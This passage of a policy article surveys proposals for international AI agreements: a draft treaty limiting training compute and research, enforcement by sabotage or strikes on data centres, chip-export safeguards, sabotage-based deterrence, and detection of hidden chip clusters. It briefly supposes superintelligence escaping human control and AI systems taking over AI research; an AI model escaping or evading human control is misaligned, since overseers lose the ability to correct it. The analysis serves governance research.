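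These limits are low. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train V3, so the agreement would have banned it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than a hobbyist would spend. At half speed, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

Better algorithms would weaken the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for four years, 16 chips could do in nine days what now takes them two years. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips.

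A research ban would be much harder to check than a limit on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help, including rewards for whistleblowers and AI programs that inspect a company's code. But about half of the innovations behind two well-known models needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. AI systems may also take over most AI research, and they are easier to copy and hide than scientists. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

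### From complaint to attack

Under the draft, a government that suspects another member of cheating would first ask for an explanation, due within five days. The council could then order a "challenge inspection", and the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the member give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

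These actions include computer sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. Any member could take them against another member or an outsider on "credible evidence", without waiting for the council. The draft calls them a last resort. Except in an emergency, members should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. A member that acts would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action afterwards.

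The consensus rule would hinder inspections but protect states that attack. China and the United States could each veto a challenge inspection on their own territory. If the United States attacked a data centre, the council would apparently need American agreement to find that it had acted wrongly. The veto worked similarly under snapback, but a mistaken use of snapback would have led only to sanctions, while a mistaken Protective Action could start a war.

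Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the UN sanctions on Iran, Stuxnet, the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025, and the inspections and bombing of Iraq in the 1990s. They add that a precedent shows that governments can take such a step, but not that it will work. Iran's output of enriched uranium rose after Stuxnet, and inspectors have been unable to account for the country's stock since the 2025 strikes.

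The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence, but a training run is not an armed attack. The agreement's members also cannot waive the rights of a country that never joined.

The AI agreement's rules on leaving are much stricter than those of the NPT, which a state can quit with three months' notice. A state leaving the AI agreement would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Even then, other countries could take Protective Actions against it.

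### Chips in return for safeguards

Belfield proposes a milder bargain, a Secure Chips Agreement based on the NPT's safeguards condition for nuclear exports. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that meet safety and security standards, and a new International AI Agency would check compliance. Large training runs would remain legal under supervision. A country that lost access to chips could regain it by meeting the standards.

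The agreement could start small, because the United States and a few friendly governments control the chip supply. A basic register of who owns which chips would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Belfield expects China to remain outside the new agency at first. He acknowledges that the plan could antagonise China, encourage smuggling and divide countries by whether they are allowed advanced chips. In 2024 he considered smuggling relatively small, but Epoch AI's later estimate for China makes that view hard to maintain.

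Belfield also argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because they soon become outdated. This is true while companies are racing, since a developer with old chips falls behind. It would not be true under the ban that Scher and colleagues propose, because if the best permitted models stopped improving, a hidden stock of 2025 chips would remain useful for breaking the rules as long as they worked.

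### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to restrain each other even without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return. They argue that a country with the only superintelligence could dominate the others, so no great power would let a rival build one undisturbed. A country has little reason to start such a project if it knows its rival would sabotage it.

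In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja compare the threat of sabotage against AI projects with American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear programme. They would aim the threat mainly at projects in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. They also want governments to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, agree on escalation steps and eventually accept inspections.

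Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a country loses about as much by giving up its project as it would if a rival sabotaged it. Suppose the project is worth 100 and sabotage has an 80% chance of ending it. Going ahead is still worth 20 on average and stopping is worth nothing, so the threat deters only if going ahead also brings other expected losses of more than 20. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would, because the country would have to spend heavily on protection and face escalating responses. On this reasoning, much of the deterrent effect comes from the risk of a wider conflict.

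Another objection is that governments cannot see a rival's progress clearly. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold warns that a government might mistake an ordinary cloud computing project for a dangerous one, or miss a breakthrough in algorithms that needed no new data centre. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Each side might also attack early because it expected the other to. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers exist in any race to superintelligence and that inspections would reduce them. But rivals would have to agree to those inspections, so a stable form of deterrence would need much of the cooperation that a treaty does.

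Experts also disagree about how quickly AI systems could reach superintelligence by improving themselves. David Abecassis, a co-author of the draft treaty, has argued that it might take days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most forecasts put it at months to years.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence might buy time but doubts that it could stop progress for good, because better algorithms and chips would eventually make large data centres unnecessary. If companies also learned to protect themselves against hacking, missiles might be the only credible threat left, which would risk nuclear war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security at AI companies would have to be strong enough to keep criminals from stealing models but weak enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt the work.

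Stuxnet is a poor model for this kind of deterrence because its makers disguised the damage as ordinary breakdowns. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a victim must recognise that it was attacked, even if it doesn't know who did it.

### Scarcity, visibility and delay

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include inspectors at data centres, but only three include export controls on AI chips, two include financial intelligence, and two include identity checks on cloud customers. The proposals therefore focus on monitoring known chips, although Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

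An agreement among suppliers to refuse sales would work better for AI chips than for most nuclear equipment, because few companies make the chips or the machines used to produce them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that members could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, or halt production if tracking failed. The draft treaty presumes approval for selling chips to another member but requires the council's consent for selling chipmaking machines. Machines are treated more strictly because chips last only a few years, while a factory can supply a country long after it has left the agreement. The technical body would track every such transfer, whereas Nuclear Suppliers Group members need not report the sales they approve. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips but probably could not join as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangement, under which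 the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants although Taiwan is not a party to the NPT.

Refusing to sell does nothing about chips that countries already have. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's finding that known companies own 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and the rest belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Satellites can reliably spot data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, mainly by their cooling equipment. The table sets the views of Scher and colleagues on finding hidden chips beside the time those chips would need for a banned training run, assuming the same half speed as before:

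| Hidden H100s | How easily governments could find them | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easily | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | With difficulty | 4 months |

A site too small for satellites to notice could finish a banned run in days or weeks. With present methods, one such run would produce a model weaker than DeepSeek's V3, so it would not be a catastrophe. The low limit gives enforcers a margin for error, but better algorithms would reduce that margin every year.

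Customs officers would find the draft treaty easier to apply than the rules on maraging steel. Members would have to announce every transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead and get approval, so any unannounced shipment would be a violation, and officers would not have to prove what the buyer meant to do with the chips. However, the cargo is small: about 390 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in a month, and they would fit in 49 standard servers, which one lorry could carry. Intercepting some shipments can delay a nuclear programme that needs thousands of centrifuges, but a single load of chips that gets through may be enough for a banned training run. Members could search cargo in their own ports and airports, but they would have no new right to board an outsider's ship at sea.

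**Cloud customers.** Cloud companies might check their customers, much as banks do under FATF standards, if suppliers refused chips to companies that did not. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) ask separately whether the chips are still where they should be, whether the customer is genuine, and whether the customer is using them for something forbidden. They examine checks that the US government, exporters or approved auditors could be carrying out within about a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls currently depend on somebody being able to answer such questions but do not provide the means to do so.

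A cloud company can cut off a customer who breaks the rules the same day, so this method can keep up with changes in AI. International supervision may be too slow, since a round of FATF reviews takes nearly six years. If algorithms kept improving at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computing power needed for a given model would fall several hundredfold in that time.

**Listings.** A sanctions listing, which freezes a target's assets and bars business with it, would hurt an AI company that depends on foreign investors, customers and cloud services, but would do little to a secret government project that needs none of them. Officials also have to know whom to list, which was difficult with Karl Lee because he used front companies. Skilled people may be the scarcest input that listings can target. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to advanced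 AI. Some of them might report a secret project, particularly if other countries offered their families asylum. Their scarcity would matter less if AI systems took over the research.

The easiest target for saboteurs to see is a huge data centre, which inspectors or satellites could also find. A successful attack might delay one project by months, which could be valuable if governments used the time to negotiate. But it would leave the algorithms and trained researchers in place.

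For all five methods, the value of a delay depends on its purpose. In a race, a country gains from slowing its rival only while it stays ahead. Delay is itself the aim of an agreement to postpone superintelligence, so even six months would be useful if safety researchers made progress in that time.

### When the enforcers are the leading developers

Most of the states that enforced the nuclear rules already had nuclear weapons, and stopping Iran did not require them to give any up. In AI, the United States and China have the strongest means of enforcement, but they are also the leading developers, so an agreement would have to restrain them most.

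Together, the United States and China could put enormous pressure on any other country. Chinese companies helped many targets of earlier enforcement evade it, including Iran's missile makers and oil sellers. If China helped enforce an AI agreement, a third country such as Saudi Arabia would find it very difficult to buy advanced chips anywhere.

The same tools are much weaker when the United States and China use them against each other. Washington has been wary of sanctioning China's largest companies, and in 2025 it gave up some technology controls in exchange for rare earths. Even severe sanctions would leave China with the chips it already owns and factories that make more. China could cut off rare earth supplies to the United States but could not shut American companies out of the dollar system. Either country could also veto the Security Council's response to its own violation.

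Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer precedent for this part of the problem. Scher and colleagues borrow parts of it too, including inspections and a promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. The main penalty for cheating under such treaties was that the other side would stop complying. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of breaking their treaty on medium-range missiles, and left it in 2019. That penalty might be enough for AI if both governments expect superintelligence to escape human control, since each would then lose by restarting the race. But a government that expects the winner to dominate the world may think a few months of secret work are worth the risk.

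*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many stress how poorly the two technologies match. AI software is intangible, private companies lead its development, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has persuaded governments of the danger. Like uranium, chips are a physical input that governments can control, but they emit no radiation for inspectors to detect. Nuclear technology also has no equivalent of publishing a finished model's weights for anyone to copy. Baker is more hopeful, arguing in one of the works that governments could verify compliance with an AI agreement about as well as with past nuclear ones if they concentrated on chips and prepared the methods in advance.

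Hatz concludes that the comparison is still useful, though not as a template. It provides concepts such as deterrence, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and offers cautionary examples of failed plans. One is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In their account, the NPT became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

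China could raise the same objection to Belfield's agreement, because it would start with the United States and its allies deciding who may buy chips. The draft treaty avoids this by giving China an equal veto, but China could also use that veto to block action against itself.
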